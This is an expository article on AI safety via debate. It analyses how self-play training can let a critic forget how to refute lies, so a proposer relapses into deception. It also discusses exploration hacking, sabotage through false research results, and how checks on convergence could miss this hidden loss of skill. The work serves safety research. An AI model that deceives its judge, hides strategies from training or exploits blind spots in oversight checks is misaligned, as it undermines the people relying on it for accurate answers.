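# Forgetting and strategy cycling in self-play debate training

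## Debate training and the cycle its authors feared

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems to answer questions that people cannot easily check. Two copies of a model argue over an answer in front of a judge, and training rewards the copy that wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is part of scalable oversight, which is research on how to give AI systems accurate feedback when their supervisors lack the skill or time to evaluate the work.

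The method discourages lying through competition, since a copy that lies can lose if its opponent is able to expose the lie. In the same paper, Irving and colleagues recognized that success might weaken this protection. Once both copies answer honestly, neither encounters lies in training, so both may forget how to expose them, and then lying can win again.

### The game

In its simplest form a debate runs as follows.

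1. Both debaters see the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be identical.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum: one side's gain is the other's loss, so each debater aims only to raise its own chance of winning.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to consider the line of argument on which the two sides still disagree, not everything that bears on the choice.

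Irving and colleagues hope that honesty is the best strategy in debate because, they claim, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a false story consistent with whatever the opponent raises, while the opponent needs only one flaw that the judge can see. If that is right, a lie loses to a competent opponent, and two debaters at their best both tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They treat the claim as an empirical matter, and their own test was small. One player argued for the true label of a handwritten digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to a program that judged from those pixels alone. With six pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the games. Both players chose their moves by search, not training, so the experiment could not have shown a learned skill fading.

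In the 2018 game, the debaters choose what to argue for and may agree, so neither has to lie. Irving and colleagues count this as a strength because the rules don't assign anyone to fool the judge. It also means that lies can disappear from training altogether. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that some earlier experiments with language models instead made debaters argue for a wrong answer half of the time. Debaters in that set-up keep encountering wrong answers throughout training.

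Much recent work uses a one-sided version of debate, in which a proposer gives an answer and a critic attacks it. Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had a single Gemini model play both roles on mathematics problems before a weaker, fixed judge model. If the proposer received a fraction *r* of the judge's votes, the critic received 1 − *r*. Their proposer held its accuracy far longer than one trained without a critic. Debate requires evenly matched sides, because a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. Using one model for both roles keeps them matched, but it also means that every change to the proposer changes the critic.

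Debate in this sense is a way of training a model, and the debate may stop when training ends. In *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, Wells and colleagues (2026) remark that many safety researchers miss this. Wells and colleagues expect a typical deployed system to produce only the proposal, with no argument, and Irving and colleagues likewise thought it was enough for the model to state its answer and stop. Any honesty in that answer must then come from what the model learned in training.

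### Self-play, checkpoints and equilibrium

Debate training uses reinforcement learning. The debating model makes an attempt, the judge's verdict becomes a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make well-rewarded attempts more likely. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training.

Self-play means training a model against itself. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, define it to include training against both copies of the current model and past versions. The usual opponent is the current version, and the choice matters for debate because a past version may still lie in ways that the current one no longer does.

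Training is on-policy when the model learns only from behaviour that its current version produces. An on-policy debater therefore practises against a lie only if a copy of the current model tells that lie during training.

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. For one-sided debate, write $w(p, c)$ for the probability that the judge sides with proposer strategy $p$ against critic strategy $c$. The pair $(p^*, c^*)$ is an equilibrium if, for every alternative $p$ and $c$,

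$$w(p, c^*) \le w(p^*, c^*) \le w(p^*, c).$$

The left-hand inequality means that no other proposer strategy, including lying, does better against this critic, and the right-hand one means that no other critic does better against this proposer. The pair can therefore fail to be an equilibrium even if every recorded debate is honest, because the critic might still fall for a lie that the proposer hasn't told.

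### From honesty back to lying

Irving and colleagues raise this worry twice in their 2018 paper. Early on, they list stable training among their hopes, noting that without it agents might become honest, forget how to defend against dishonesty, and lose to "dishonest fluctuations". Later they describe the cycle in stages. Both agents learn to expose flaws as they become honest. Once both are honest, they lose that skill, or at least the part of it that deals with lies. One agent then starts lying again and wins for a while.

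A small example makes this easier to follow. Suppose a long contest problem comes down, halfway through, to the equation

$$x(x-2) = 3(x-2),$$

and the question asks how many solutions there are. There are two, since both $x = 2$ and $x = 3$ work. A proposer can instead divide both sides by $x - 2$, get $x = 3$, and announce a single solution. The algebra looks tidy, but dividing by $x - 2$ is illegitimate when $x$ is 2, and that is precisely the solution that goes missing. A good critic quotes the line, puts 2 into the original equation, and shows the judge that both sides come to zero.

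The announced answer is a lie, which here means a false answer or argument that a debater puts forward because it may win, whether or not anything in the model amounts to an intention to deceive. The critic's refutation skill against a lie is the probability that the critic exposes it well enough for the judge to rule against it. This skill is measured separately for each lie, since a critic that is excellent at spotting a bad division may still be very poor at spotting a misquoted theorem.

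In an example with invented numbers, an honest solution wins 60% of its debates, because judges err and critics nitpick. At the start of training, the critic catches the bad division only 20% of the time. The lie therefore wins 80% of its debates, more than an honest solution does, and the proposer tells it often. The critic gets plenty of practice and earns reward when it finds the missing solution, so it learns to catch the bad division 90% of the time. The lie now wins only 10% of its debates, and the proposer learns to treat $x = 2$ as a separate case. At this point both sides are honest, and the critic can still catch the bad division.

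Over thousands of further updates, every proposal handles the case correctly, and the critic is rewarded for pointing out other flaws, such as skipped steps or ambiguous wording. Those updates change the same weights the critic relies on to catch the bad division. Suppose that skill falls to 30%. Nobody notices, because no debate exercises the skill and the win rates look the same.

Then the proposer, whose output is always somewhat random, divides by $x - 2$ again. The critic complains about notation, and the judge accepts the proof. When the critic refutes the lie 30% of the time, the lie wins 70% of its debates and honest proofs win 60%, so training makes the lie more common. This continues until the lie is frequent enough for the critic to practice refuting it again.

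The players are already out of equilibrium during the quiet middle stretch, though the transcripts would not show it. The proposer is honest but could gain by lying, so the left-hand inequality fails.

Irving and colleagues sensibly limited their claim to forgetting how to point out "at least" lies. Honest debaters still make mistakes, so a critic can keep practising on those, and some of that practice may carry over to lies, since an accidental bad division and a deliberate one look alike. The 2018 paper has no data on how much carries over to lies that no honest proposer would produce by mistake. It presents the cycle as something "one could imagine", not as something observed.

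They wrote that training can sometimes avoid bad cycles by drawing opponents from an opponent pool, a store of checkpoints from different steps of training, so that the model occasionally debates an earlier, dishonest version. They warned that a pool isn't guaranteed to work and isn't always necessary, since the first version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used one and later versions did not.

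Irving and colleagues also knew of no theory explaining why self-play should converge to optimal play. A later textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), reports a proof that self-play converges to equilibrium in zero-sum games of perfect information, where each player sees everything that has happened, and warns of cycling in other games. Debate with alternating public statements looks like a perfect-information game, but Irving and colleagues note that a model's limited capacity can make such a game behave like one with hidden information, and every real model has limited capacity. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the support for self-play with neural networks and search, the kind that mastered Go, as empirical rather than a convergence theorem, so the theory does not rule out cycling in debate training.

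### Why a safety argument needs the refutation to last

An occasional relapse matters more when debate is used to support a safety case than when it is only used to get better mathematics answers. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, outlines one for a somewhat superhuman research agent inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, perhaps twelve hours, and sends out something like a research paper. The danger is sabotage, for instance through false results.

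Buhl and colleagues' argument depends on four claims: debate training reaches an approximate equilibrium; at such an equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases; during deployment, its error rate stays within a slightly looser limit ε; and errors at that rate cannot add up to a catastrophe in that setting.

The cycle threatens the first of these before deployment. Buhl and colleagues mean an equilibrium between the models' policies, or overall ways of playing, rather than between moves in individual debates. They suggest diminishing returns and outputs that look roughly reasonable as evidence that training has settled, but two honest debaters that had forgotten how to catch a bad division would meet both criteria. Buhl and colleagues think the main obstacle is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them,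 though they call this "mostly a hunch". A model can also forget a strategy without avoiding it in this way.

The published form of the protocol they had in mind still depends on convergence. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proves that, if the training method converges to equilibrium and the arguments meet certain conditions, the trained debater answers correctly with probability at least 1 − 5ε (this ε measures something different from the earlier one). In the comments on the forum version of UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, one critic doubted that anyone could tell when play was good enough, since further training would probably always improve the debaters a little.

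Buhl and colleagues rely on continued online training to support their claim about drift. Debate evaluates every answer and action during deployment, and the model retrains on the results every *k* steps, under the same reward as before. This is a good way to handle a change in the questions, but it less obviously addresses the cycle, which can happen while the questions stay the same. If the agent is honest, the extra debates contain no lies, so the critic still gets no practice at catching them.

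Online training helps once a lie returns, because the critic then earns reward for catching it, but it matters how long the critic takes to relearn the refutation. Buhl and colleagues call a setting low-stakes when ρ*k* is small compared with the total value at stake, where ρ is the largest loss any single decision can cause. If the critic needs *m* rounds of retraining to recover a refutation, the exposure is up to ρ*km*. The 2018 phrase "for a while" does not specify *m*.

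The claim about catastrophe also depends on when errors occur. Suppose a run consists of 1,000 actions and sabotage takes at least 50 bad ones (these figures are again invented). At an error rate of 1%, the expected number of bad actions is 10, too few for sabotage. If the agent begins the run in a lying phase, with an error rate of 10%, the expected number is 100. A low average error rate over a year of deployment would therefore give little assurance against sabotage. One of the authors conceded in the forum discussion that the low-stakes part of the sketch was its weakest, but for other reasons, such as an agent interfering with the online training.

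Buhl and colleagues do not claim that the whole argument is strong with current techniques. They also limit it to low-stakes settings, because retraining would come too late where a few errors can do great harm. In high-stakes settings, the critic would have to know the refutation the first time the lie returned.

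## How a losing lie disappears from training

The cycle that Irving and colleagues feared starts with debate working as intended. A lie keeps losing, so the proposer stops telling it. How fast and how far the lie's frequency falls determines how much practice the critic still gets at refuting it. A model with only two options is enough to work out both.

### The plain policy gradient

Suppose the proposer either solves the equation honestly or divides by $x - 2$ and loses a root. It lies with probability $p$, and lying scores $D$ less than honesty on average. In the earlier example, honest solutions won 60% of their debates and the bad division won 10% once the critic could catch it, so $D = 0.5$.

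A language model does not store $p$ directly. It computes a score for each option, the option's logit, and a function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. With two options, only the difference $\theta$ between the lie's logit and the honest one matters:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta}}.$$

If honesty scores $R$, the average reward is $R - pD$. Policy-gradient methods, the basis of much modern reinforcement learning, shift $\theta$ in whichever direction raises that average. A small change in $\theta$ changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much. With step size $k$, and with $t$ counting training steps, this gives

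$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -kD\,p(1-p), \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)\,\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -kD\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ comes in twice. It comes in once because the model learns only from what it does, so a lie that turns up in 1% of debates gets few corrections. It comes in again because the same shift in $\theta$ moves $p$ less when $p$ is already close to zero. When $p$ is small, the equation is roughly $dp/dt = -kDp^2$, and its solution is

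$$p \approx \frac{1}{kDt}.$$

With $kD = 0.1$, a proposer that starts out lying in half of its debates still lies in about 13% of them after 100 steps and about 1% after 1,000 steps. Getting down to one debate in 10,000 takes roughly 100,000 steps.

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that the slow decline is not a quirk of having two options. With exact gradients and any finite number of options, the shortfall in reward shrinks like $1/t$, and they also proved a lower bound of the same form, so the plain method cannot do better. (They give each option its own logit, which doubles the constant in the equation above.)

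In their analysis, though, an option's logit rises whenever that option scores above the model's current average, even if honesty would score higher. They simulated three options worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. In debate terms, these could be an honest proof, a subtle lie that usually survives and a crude lie that usually loses. They tried two starting points, both with 94% probability on the worst option. With 5% on the best option and 1% on the second-best, the model was close to optimal within 100 steps. With 1% on the best and 5% on the second-best, it drifted towards the second-best option and took more than 7,000 steps to move away from it. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) describes worse cases, in which the number of steps grows exponentially, and explains that progress stalls whenever the best option's current probability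 is close to zero. A lie that loses to honesty can therefore persist if honest answers are rare at the start or become rare during training.

### Faster updates

Some algorithms drop one of the two factors. The natural gradient rescales each update by how much it changes the model's behaviour, which cancels the penalty for rarity in the equation for $\theta$. Multiplicative updates get to the same place by multiplying each option's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. Either way,

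$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -kD, \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = -kD\,p(1-p),$$

and $p$ falls exponentially. With $kD = 0.1$ and the same starting point, the lie is below 0.01% after 100 steps.

Biologists know this equation as the replicator dynamics, a model of how fitter types spread through a population. In *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) adapted it to train neural networks by changing one line of the policy gradient. Unlike ordinary policy gradient updates, the resulting updates are not weighted by how often the model plays each option. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software framework for reinforcement learning in games, lists this as a practical benefit.

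Hennes and colleagues note that the replicator dynamics eliminates dominated strategies, which are those that do worse than some alternative whatever the opponent does. The bad division isn't dominated, since it beats any critic that misses it. The lie declines exponentially while $D$ stays positive, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will stay away after the critic changes.

In the limiting case, a lie disappears after a single defeat. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) analyses an idealised proposer that keeps a list of possible answers with their supporting arguments and removes each pair the first time it loses. A critic facing this proposer can refute each lie only once, because it never sees that lie again. However quickly the proposer learns, it removes only pairs that lose. In one run in the same analysis, it happens to start with a false pair that incurs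 no loss, so it never changes its answer and is wrong in every round.

Selection can remove lies nearly as abruptly. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used best-of-*n* sampling as a low-compute stand-in for debate training. This method draws *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If 30% of a model's answers are lies, and every lie scores below every honest answer, a lie is kept only when all *n* answers are lies. For *n* = 10, that happens about six times in a million.

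### How often the critic still meets the lie

In the update mentioned earlier, Wells and colleagues ran 512 debates per training step, eight on each of 64 questions. At that rate, a lie the proposer tells once in 10,000 debates appears about once every 20 steps.

Under the plain policy gradient with $kD = 0.1$, the critic still encounters the lie five or six times per step after 1,000 steps, and about 12,000 times over the next 9,000 steps. The total grows without limit, but only logarithmically. Under multiplicative updates, the expected number of encounters in all of training after step 100 is about 0.2.

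Both counts assume that the proposer could tell the lie on every question. If the bad division fits one question in 1,000, a proposer that uses it in one of every 10,000 suitable debates uses it about once in 20,000 steps.

It is hard to say which law is closer to real debate training. Wells and colleagues used a fairly standard policy gradient, which favours the slow law. But in a neural network, an update on one question also changes the odds of lying on many others, so $k$ is neither constant nor known. The figures are therefore poor forecasts, though they are useful for comparing the laws.

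There is some direct evidence that losing lies disappear. In a 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues instructed a proposer to give wrong answers, but by late in training it ignored the instruction and solved the problems. This also happened without a critic, so it is evidence about clumsy lies that a judge can often reject unaided. Lies that only a skilled critic can expose are the harder case, and they are the ones that matter for strategy cycling.

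### What a KL penalty leaves behind

So far nothing has held the lie up. Many training methods add something that does: a penalty for moving away from the starting model, or reference model. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they separate. If $\pi_0$ is the reference model, $\pi$ the model in training and $R(y)$ the reward for output $y$, training maximises

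$$\sum_y \pi(y)R(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

where $\beta$ is the size of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the solution. Differentiate with respect to each $\pi(y)$, with a multiplier $\lambda$ to keep the probabilities summing to one, and set the result to zero:

$$R(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

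The result is older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it through control theory in the 2000s and says that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

For a lie with probability $p_0$ under the reference model and a reward gap $G$ between honesty and the lie, the odds of lying at the optimum are

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,e^{-G/\beta}.$$

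Suppose the reference model lies 30% of the time and the gap is 2, the largest possible when a win scores +1 and a loss −1. A penalty of 1 leaves the lie in about 5.5% of debates, while a penalty of 0.1 leaves it in about one in a billion. The gap matters as much as the penalty. With the earlier gap of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.1, the lie remains in about 0.3% of debates, or one or two in every step of 512.

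*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves, for a related game, that such a penalty keeps the probability of every option above zero, provided the reference model does, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse. This is correct but helps the critic little, because a lie with a probability of one in a billion would turn up only about once every two million steps. The minimum probability also scales with the starting rate, so it is lowest for lies that the reference model would almost never tell, including ones that the proposer discovers during training.

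The formula also doesn't guarantee where a real network ends up, because it describes the best of all possible policies, which the network may be unable to represent. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the qualitative prediction that, in this case, a small KL penalty pushes training towards a handful of rewarded outputs. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the pressure to concentrate comes from maximising average reward, and a KL penalty only counteracts it and needs careful tuning. If both papers are right, the lie can become less likely than the formula's minimum, and honest solutions may also become less varied.

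Some methods reward randomness with an entropy bonus, which amounts to a KL penalty towards a model that picks every option equally often. Mei and colleagues showed that training with such a bonus converges exponentially fast. The lie's frequency then drops quickly but levels off at a value that depends on the size of the bonus, regardless of how often the starting model told the lie.

### One lie, a family of lies, every false answer

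The bad division is one of a family of lies in which the proposer cancels a factor that might be zero, such as $x + 5$ or $\sin x$, and loses roots. The critic can expose any of them by finding the values that make the cancelled factor zero and putting them into the original equation. If the family contains 200 lies and the proposer tells each of them once in 10,000 debates, one of them appears in 2% of debates, or about ten of the 512 debates in each step. The critic may go 20 steps without seeing the bad division and still use the same check several times per step.

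Because these moves are related, they can also disappear together. A network that learns to treat zero as a separate case will probably stop making several of them at once, because that habit blocks them all. So the more broadly the proposer's honesty generalises, the fewer false moves are left for the critic to practise on, and the sooner that practice ends.

Getting rid of every false answer is much harder. The equations above assume that the proposer has an honest option and only needs to choose it more often, but a proposer that cannot solve the problem has no correct solution to switch to. Irving and colleagues wanted the judge to reward a debater that admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified, which would supply an honest option. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the prompt told the proposer that all questions were solvable and asked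 for a final answer, so a stuck proposer had to guess. Their debate-trained proposer peaked at about 75% accuracy on held-out problems. At that rate, with 512 debates per step, the critic would see about 128 wrong answers at each step.

This is a serious objection to the broad form of the premise, since a critic with 128 wrong answers per step still has plenty to criticise. It gives less reason to think the critic will stay able to catch particular lies. Honest mistakes come from what the model finds difficult, whereas a lie survives because it persuades the judge, and the two need not overlap. A slip in algebra, for example, does not lead a proposer to invent a quotation from a textbook. Because one model plays both roles, the critic probably cannot recognise some of the surviving mistakes either. Honest mistakes also become rare as the proposer masters the task.

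### Free debaters and assigned sides

How much of this applies depends heavily on who chooses the debaters' answers. In much of the experimental work on debate with language models, the experimenters assign them. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) gives each debater an answer to defend. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) instructs debaters not to concede or abandon their statement.

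A false answer assigned in this way keeps appearing in training however often it loses. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters on questions about short stories, with one debater defending the correct answer and the other a tempting wrong one. Their algorithm learned from pairs of speeches that defended the same side of the same question, preferring the one that left the judge more confident in that side. The model could therefore learn to argue a false answer better or worse, but no update taught it to argue false answers less often. Particular arguments for a false answer could still disappear.

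Irving and colleagues also assigned one player to lie in their digit experiment, but for a different reason. They argued that if the honest player beats any liar, a debater trained to optimal play would become honest. Assigning a liar is a sensible way to test whether lies lose, but it cannot show what happens after debaters stop lying.

When one debater chooses its side and the opponent must take the other, one side is still wrong in every debate, just as when sides are assigned. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) studied this arrangement, called "open debate", in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They did so without any training, by selecting debates in which a debater's assigned side matched the answer the model would have given anyway. The model preferred the right answer on 88% of questions about a supplied article, 84% of questions without one and 71% of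 questions with images. They left to future work the version in which both debaters choose freely and may agree.

When Wells and colleagues let the debaters choose which solution to defend, the two often gave essentially the same one. They then either agreed, if the rules allowed it, or argued over superficial or irrelevant details. This observation is informal and comes without a count, and it does not show that training removed lies. The starting model was already good at the competition problems used, so the debaters could have agreed because both copies got the answer right. Whatever the cause, when the shared solution is right, the critic has no error to practice refuting.

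The share of debates with at least one false answer depends on the protocol. As a rough estimate, suppose a model answers correctly with probability $a$ and two copies make their mistakes independently. The share is then $1 - a^2$ when both choose freely, and $1 - a$ in one-sided debate, which has only one proposal.

| Who chooses the answer | 75% accuracy | 95% accuracy | 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
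| Nobody: opposite sides assigned | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One debater; the opponent takes the other side | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Both debaters | 44% | 10% | 2% |
| The proposer, in one-sided debate | 25% | 5% | 1% |

It is optimistic to assume that the two debaters make errors independently, because two copies of a model tend to fail on the same hard questions. These shared failures lower the figures for free debaters towards those for one-sided debate. When both copies also choose the same wrong answer, neither has an obvious incentive to expose it.

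Choosing which questions to train on can offset some of this. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) samples several answers to each question and discards questions on which every answer earns the same reward, so the remaining questions always have differing answers to debate. Computing those rewards requires known correct answers, which debate is supposed to do without, and fewer questions pass the filter as the model improves. Forcing debaters to lie would make the filter unnecessary, but it would abandon the rule that no debater has to lie.

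Wells and colleagues instead moved to one-sided debate because it builds in disagreement. The critic has to attack even correct proposals, so it can keep making false arguments long after the proposer has become honest. If the rules allow a rebuttal, the proposer practices answering those arguments, but the critic practices exposing false proposals only when the proposer makes them.

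## Why honesty depends on a refutation that is no longer used

Once the proposer stops lying, the critic's ability to expose lies no longer decides any debate. It still matters because the threat of refutation makes lying a losing strategy. But debates with an honest proposer look the same whether or not the critic could still refute a lie.

Irving and colleagues came close to making this point in 2018 while discussing debaters that might try to manipulate the judge. A system is safer if its agents stay honest throughout training, and also if debate can correct a sudden, large defection. They wrote that a system that is safe only because its agents have stayed honest is probably not stable under large disturbances.

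### When lying pays

A small game tree captures the situation. The proposer moves first, and the critic's choice matters here only after a lie.

```
Proposer
├── honest proof ..................... proposer wins with probability h
└── bad division
    └── Critic
        ├── shows the lost solution .... proposer loses
        └── complains about notation ... proposer wins
```

The number $h$ sums up everything that can happen after an honest proof, including unfair criticism and errors by the judge. If the critic exposes the lie with probability $q$, the lie wins with probability $1 - q$. Lying therefore pays when

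$$1 - q > h, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad q < 1 - h.$$

In the running example, honest solutions win 60% of their debates, so the threshold is 0.4. The critic's skill fell below it, from 90% to 30%. This moved the reward gap from the previous section, $D = q - (1 - h)$, from 0.5 to −0.1, so the same updates that had been removing the lie now bring it back.

The threshold differs between questions. At $h = 0.5$ the critic has to expose the lie at least half the time, while at $h = 0.9$ one time in ten is enough. If refutation skill fades at the same pace on all questions, lying becomes the better strategy first on those where an honest proposer is least likely to win. Irving and colleagues worried about one such case, in which the judge already believes the false answer. An honest proposer wins few of these debates, and the judge's prejudice also makes the lie harder to refute, so $h$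 and $q$ are both low.

Training can also move the threshold. While the proposer is honest, the critic earns its reward by attacking honest proofs. If the critic improves at this faster than the proposer improves at answering, $h$ falls. A drop in $h$ from 0.6 to 0.5 raises the skill the critic needs from 0.4 to 0.5, even if it has forgotten nothing.

### Equilibria that tolerate a weakened critic

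The equilibrium defined earlier is a Nash equilibrium. With $h = 0.6$, an honest proposer and a critic at any $q$ from 0.4 to 1 form one. The proposer cannot gain by lying, and the critic cannot gain by improving its response to lies because the proposer never lies. A critic can therefore lose more than half of its skill and still be part of an equilibrium.

Fudenberg and Levine (2016), in *Whither Game Theory?*, model aircraft hijacking with the same structure. The most dangerous hijackers gain 1 if the passengers acquiesce and lose 1 if they fight, so they stay away as long as the passengers are at least 50% likely to fight. When the threat works, no one hijacks the plane, so the passengers never have to fight.

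In 1965 the economist Reinhard Selten introduced a stricter test, now called subgame-perfect equilibrium. It requires each player to respond as well as possible in every part of the game, including parts that play never reaches. After a bad division, the critic wins if it exposes the division and loses if it doesn't, so the only subgame-perfect value is $q = 1$.

Economists often use subgame perfection to rule out empty threats, which a player would not want to carry out when the time came. The critic would want to carry out its threat, because refuting the lie wins the debate, but it may be unable to. Debate needs a critic that meets the standard of subgame perfection, but training adjusts the model only on the debates it actually has, so nothing forces training to produce that critic.

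*Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (Selten, 1975) acknowledges that subgame perfection leaves some difficulties with unreached parts of a game unresolved. One arises when a player cannot tell two positions apart. If the critic cannot distinguish a bad division from a sound one, no separate subgame starts with the lie, so subgame perfection cannot require the critic to respond correctly there.

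Selten's solution was to suppose that players occasionally slip. A trembling-hand equilibrium is the limit of equilibria in games where every available move has at least a tiny probability, as the slips become vanishingly rare. If the proposer in the tree slips into the bad division even once in a million debates, the critic does strictly better by exposing it every time, so only the equilibrium with $q = 1$ remains.

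A language model does slip, since its output is random. But the definition assumes that players respond perfectly to slips, however rare, and a learning system may not. *Learning To Be Imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995) simulated this difference in the ultimatum game, where one player offers the other a share of 40 units, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The subgame-perfect offer is 1 unit, since even one unit is better than none. In the simulation, two populations learned by the replicator dynamics, with noise from players who adopted a strategy meant for some other game.

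When proposers and responders were equally noisy, the usual offer settled at 7. It fell to 2 or 3 when responders were ten times less noisy than proposers, and reached 1 only when they were a hundred times less noisy. Refusing low offers hurts a responder only when somebody makes them, so when such offers are rare enough, random drift outweighs the pressure to accept them.

Drift preserved a costly threat in the ultimatum game, but in debate it would erode a useful one, the threat of refutation. In both cases, the outcome depends on how often the unusual move occurs relative to how fast the response to it drifts. A lie told once in 10,000 debates is a tremble in Selten's sense, but it may be far too rare to maintain a critic's skill at refuting it.

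*Evolutionary Drift and Equilibrium Selection* (Binmore and Samuelson, 1999) generalises the point. Equilibria that differ only in what players would do in situations that never arise in play form connected sets, like the range of $q$ from 0.4 to 1. The stability of such a set can depend critically on small disturbances that a simpler model leaves out.

### Why nobody notices the gap

If $q$ drops below 0.4 while the proposer stays honest, the pair is no longer a Nash equilibrium, but it can persist for some time. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines a weaker condition that fits this case. Each player responds as well as possible to its beliefs about the other, but those beliefs have to be correct only for moves that actually occur, because players see what their opponents did and not what they would have done.

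Fudenberg and Levine's later article illustrates this with a stylised account of American monetary policy in the 1960s. The Federal Reserve chose high inflation because it mistakenly believed that low inflation would cause high unemployment. As long as it kept inflation high, it got no direct evidence of what low inflation would do.

The honest proposer is in a similar position. Its probability of lying is low because it lost earlier debates when it lied, and no recent debate has shown that the critic has changed. The comparison doesn't require the model to have beliefs in any richer sense. In larger games, the relation between self-confirming and Nash equilibria is harder to establish. Fudenberg and Levine stated conditions under which a self-confirming equilibrium has a Nash outcome, but *Strongly Consistent Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Kamada, 2010) gives a counterexample to one of their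 theorems.

Some proposed checks can miss this hidden loss of skill. According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, developers can tell from the proposer's average payoff whether training has succeeded. That test relies on training having reached equilibrium. In the small tree, an honest proposer wins 60% of the time whether $q$ is 1 or 0.3.

As one check for exploration hacking, Buhl and colleagues suggest freezing the proposer and training the critic further to see whether the proposer's reward falls. An honest proposer would pass this check because the critic would have no lies to find. To detect a forgotten refutation, developers would instead have to freeze the critic and train the proposer to beat it.

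Experimentation can correct false beliefs. In a companion paper, *Steady State Learning and Nash Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993), players who live long and are very patient end up close to Nash behaviour, because they accept a short-term loss to find out what an untried move would bring. Debate training, as described so far, gives a proposer no reason to experiment, because each debate is a separate game and the judge gives no credit for information that might be useful in later ones. Random sampling still produces an occasional lie, but perhaps only after the critic has lost the skill of refuting it.

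### A model with three strategies

The tree treats the critic's skill as given. A slightly larger model lets strategies with the skill compete against strategies without it. Suppose two debaters choose their answers freely and each follows one of three strategies: honest with the refutation, honest without it, or lying. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1, so an even contest is worth 0 on average. A liar always loses to a debater that has the refutation and always beats an honest one that lacks it. Keeping the refutation reduces a debater's payoff by $c$ in every debate.

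| Payoff to the row strategy | Against honest, can refute | Against honest, cannot refute | Against liar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, can refute | $-c$ | $-c$ | $1 - c$ |
| Honest, cannot refute | $0$ | $0$ | $-1$ |
| Liar | $-1$ | $1$ | $0$ |

Let $x$, $y$ and $z$ be the shares of the three strategies, in the order of the rows. These can be shares of a population of debaters or how often one model uses each strategy. The strategies' average payoffs are $z - c$, $-z$ and $y - x$.

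When the refutation carries no penalty and nobody lies, both honest strategies earn 0. A liar would earn $y - x$, which is at most 0 when $x$ is at least one half. So every lie-free mix in which at least half can refute is an equilibrium, and there are no other equilibria. One half is the threshold $1 - h$ again, since two honest debaters each win half the time. The share that can refute may drift from 100% to 50% without any change in rewards, but below 50% lying earns more than honesty.

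A cost changes the result. At an equilibrium that uses all three strategies, each must earn the same:

$$z - c = -z = y - x.$$

The left-hand equality gives $z = c/2$. Substituting this into the other one and using $x + y + z = 1$ gives

$$x = \frac{1}{2}, \qquad y = \frac{1-c}{2}, \qquad z = \frac{c}{2}.$$

This is the only equilibrium for any $c$ between 0 and 1. To see why, suppose we add each debater's cost to its opponent's payoff. This doesn't change either debater's best choice, but it turns the game into rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes, which has only one equilibrium.

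With $c = 0.02$, half of the debaters can refute, 49% are honest but cannot, and 1% lie. The penalty $c$ for being able to refute is small, equivalent to one percentage point of win rate. It could arise if checking every cancelled factor leaves less room in a short statement for the objections that ordinary debates reward. Lying persists because if there were fewer lies to refute, debaters would do better without the skill, and lying would then become more successful.

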